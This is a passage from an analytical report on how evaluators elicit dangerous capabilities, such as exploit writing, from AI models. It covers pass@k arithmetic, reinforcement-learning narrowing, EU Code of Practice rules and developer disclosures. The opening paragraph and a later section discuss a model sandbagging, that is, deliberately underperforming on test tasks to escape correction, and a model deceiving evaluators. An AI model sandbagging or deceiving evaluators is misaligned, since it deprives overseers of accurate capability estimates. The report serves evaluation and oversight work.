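The argument for relying on further training has a gap because it assumes that a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, where training can correct it. If evaluators randomly split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, and the model sandbags on only one, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and the model is never trained on it. Narrowing can cause the same problem without any intent if reinforcement learning removed the solution to just one of the ten tasks. Evaluators can reduce the risk by putting different versions of each kind of task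 in both halves, such as the same type of bug in unrelated programs.

### Splitting the elicitation gap

Evaluators may underestimate what an attacker could do with a model trained by reinforcement learning if they made too few attempts, left out training that the attacker would do, or tested a version that no longer finds some solutions. An invented example shows why they need to measure the three effects together.

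A developer plans to publish the weights of its release model and of an earlier checkpoint. Evaluators have 100 exploit-writing tasks, and the developer considers a model dangerous if an attacker could use it to solve 50 of them. The attacker can make 1,000 attempts at each task and can train either version. The success rates per attempt are:

| Tasks | Release model | Earlier checkpoint | Release model, trained | Earlier checkpoint, trained |
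|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 routine | 50% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 narrowed | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 30% |
| 20 rare in both | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 5% |
| 40 beyond both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anyone can find demonstrations for the tasks that are rare in both versions, so training helps both versions with those. No demonstrations exist for the narrowed tasks, and the release model samples too few successes on them for reinforcement learning to build on. The formula for pass@k then gives the average number of tasks solved:

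| Version | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10 attempts after training | 1,000 attempts after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release model | 20.2 | 34.5 | 28.0 | 41.9 |
| Earlier checkpoint | 21.5 | 52.6 | 47.5 | 60.0 |

The evaluators begin by giving the release model ten attempts per task without further training, and it solves about 20 tasks. Switching to the earlier checkpoint raises the score to 21.5. Allowing 1,000 attempts raises it to 52.6, which is past the danger threshold, and further training raises it to 60.

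Suppose the evaluators had changed one thing at a time, always starting from the release model with ten attempts. The earlier checkpoint would have added 1.3 tasks, the extra attempts 14.3 and the training 7.8. The attacker can solve 60 tasks, but adding these three gains to the starting score gives only about 44, which looks safe. The sum is too low because the earlier checkpoint's main advantage, on the narrowed tasks, hardly shows until it gets more attempts or training.

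The size of each part also depends on the order in which the changes are made. Changing the checkpoint adds 1.3 tasks if it comes first and 18.1 if it comes last. A developer who measured this effect only at ten attempts could truthfully report that the choice of checkpoint made almost no difference. In other cases, adding the separate effects gives too high a total, because if more attempts and further training would each recover the same ten tasks, the sum counts those tasks twice.

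Evaluators should therefore test the full combination that the attacker could use. If they can't do this for every task, they can test a random sample. Adding a fixed allowance of, say, ten tasks to the first score would have been too little in the example, where the gap was 40.

Once the developer has tested the full combination, the safety margin mainly has to cover chance and later improvements. Suppose the attacker's best combination solves 38 of 100 tasks, against the same threshold of 50. If the tasks are a random sample of the ones that matter, the 95% upper limit on the true share is about 46%. That leaves four percentage points for better tools and methods discovered after release. If the developer's earlier models typically gained ten points in the first six months after release, four points is too small a margin for a claim meant to last six months.

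### How much elicitation is enough

Researchers disagree about whether any amount of testing can show that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that it can't, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a task might pick up what it lacks from the material it reads while working. Google DeepMind calls the right amount of elicitation effort an open question.

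Others accept that scores are lower bounds and propose ways to report and use them. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the computing budget runs out, and wants evaluators to report the whole curve of score against compute. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that an attacker with somewhat better methods still couldn't cause serious harm.

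A common reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that the developer's claim only has to cover a stated attacker with a stated budget, not everything the model could ever do. For example, a developer might claim that until the end of June, a person with an ordinary account, public tools and $10,000 has at most a 5% chance of getting a working exploit for any given program in a test set. Evaluators can check this by trying harder than that person could. At $10 an attempt, the budget buys 1,000 attempts. To support the claim by sampling alone, evaluators would need to see about 58,000 attempts fail on each program.

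Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for misuse, where evaluators can even give themselves advantages over the attacker, such as a model without refusal training and the ability to fine-tune it. But evaluators may not be able to match a hostile government, whose best methods and data are secret. For a model acting on its own, outdoing a human attacker isn't the right standard, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out. The reply is therefore persuasive about attackers with limited resources who can't get the weights, but much less persuasive about governments or the model itself.

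### How the attacker changes

If the developer publishes the weights, attackers have nearly the same access as the evaluators and can keep improving their methods for years. Goemans and colleagues point out that the developer can't effectively take such a model offline, so the safety case has to cover a longer period. In the invented example, publishing only the release model would limit the attacker to about 42 tasks at first. But if someone later posted solutions to a few of the narrowed tasks, anyone could train the release model on them and perhaps recover the rest.

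Keeping the weights private helps only until open models catch up. AISI measured the lag between open and closed models on cyber tasks at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and has since found a shorter one. A developer therefore can't count on much more than half a year before attackers can use an equally capable model without going through a company's account system.

Barnett and Thiergart stress that a safety case that relies on evaluators having better access than attackers also relies on the developer keeping the weights secure. Theft can end that advantage at once. Because of narrowing, old checkpoints need protection too. If an earlier version still samples solutions that the release model has lost, the developer should guard it as carefully as the release model, or delete it.

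An attacker with a fixed budget can do more as token prices fall. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a human, and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. If the price of a token fell to a twentieth, an attacker could afford the larger limit for what the smaller one costs today. The developer should therefore state the budget in attempts and tokens as well as money, and recalculate it when prices change.

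### What the EU requires

The European Union's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose AI models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation must be at least as capable as that of attackers in the relevant scenario, and the model must have at least the tools it will have in ordinary use. Examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, better scaffolding and more computing power during the test.

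This standard depends on a stated attacker, and other parts of the chapter support it. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must get adequate computing budgets and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model. Signatories must also set a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation. They must give the EU's AI Office a report explaining how they elicited the model and what conditions would invalidate their justification. They must update the report if further training, new tools or more computing power materially change what the model can do.

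None of these rules sets a number of attempts or requires comparison with a base model or earlier checkpoint. A developer could follow the wording closely and still miss narrowing, although "state-of-the-art" elicitation arguably includes checking for it. Signatories must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. If refusals caused 10% of the failures, a random sample of five failures would include no refusals 59% of the time.

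The exemption from independent external evaluation needs particular care. A signatory can skip this evaluation for a risk if the new model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on some quick benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to think that the risk has grown. After reinforcement learning, a Gemma model in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues solved fewer puzzles on the first attempt but nearly twice as many within 1,024 attempts. A benchmark that allows a single attempt would have made that model look weaker, and a developer who never measured coverage would have had no other reason to think that the risk had grown.

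The rules for these models took effect in August 2025. Models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines.

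The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the requests concerned model safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received them.

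### What developers disclose

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' public reports with Appendix 3.2. It found descriptions of elicitation methods in the reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none in those from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Anthropic reported pass@5 on long virology tasks and used helpful-only versions in its weapons tests. OpenAI reported pass@12 on hacking tasks and used specially trained versions where it considered them relevant, but didn't specify in which tests. Google DeepMind made between 10 and 50 attempts at its hacking tasks. If a model solves a task in 0.2% of attempts, even 50 attempts have less than a 10% chance of producing a solution.

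The July update of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to early June, records that Meta had begun to disclose much more. Meta tested a helpful-only version of its Muse Spark model and described the results of sensitive biology tests as lower bounds, because the model had no external tools. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 both as a launch checkpoint and in a version that refused less. Google DeepMind described the changes it made to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round of safety tests, but the limits from those tests may not apply to the released version.

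The institute found no mention of biological or hacking risk tests for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Signing the Code doesn't guarantee public disclosure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Mistral among the companies that signed it, while Meta did not. Mistral may have told the AI Office more than it published.

In its entries on biological and hacking tests, the institute doesn't record any developer comparing its release model with a base model. Developers may have made this comparison privately, but outsiders can't tell from these disclosures whether reinforcement learning narrowed what the models can do.

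### What a reviewer should ask to see

- The exact claim, including who the attacker is, which weights they could get, their budget in money, attempts and tokens, and the date on which the claim expires.
- The checkpoint that the evaluators tested, and every change to the model since then.
- Pass@k curves for that checkpoint and an earlier one on the same tasks, with a list of the tasks gained and lost.
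- For each unsolved task, the number of genuine attempts, the upper bound on the success rate, the token limit and the decoding settings.
- The results of further training, with the starting checkpoint, the data and the scores on held-out tasks.
- At least one test that combines the most capable version the attacker could get, the attacker's full number of attempts and further training, with the reasoning behind the safety margin.
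- A random sample of failed attempts, large enough to reveal refusals, broken tools and grading errors.
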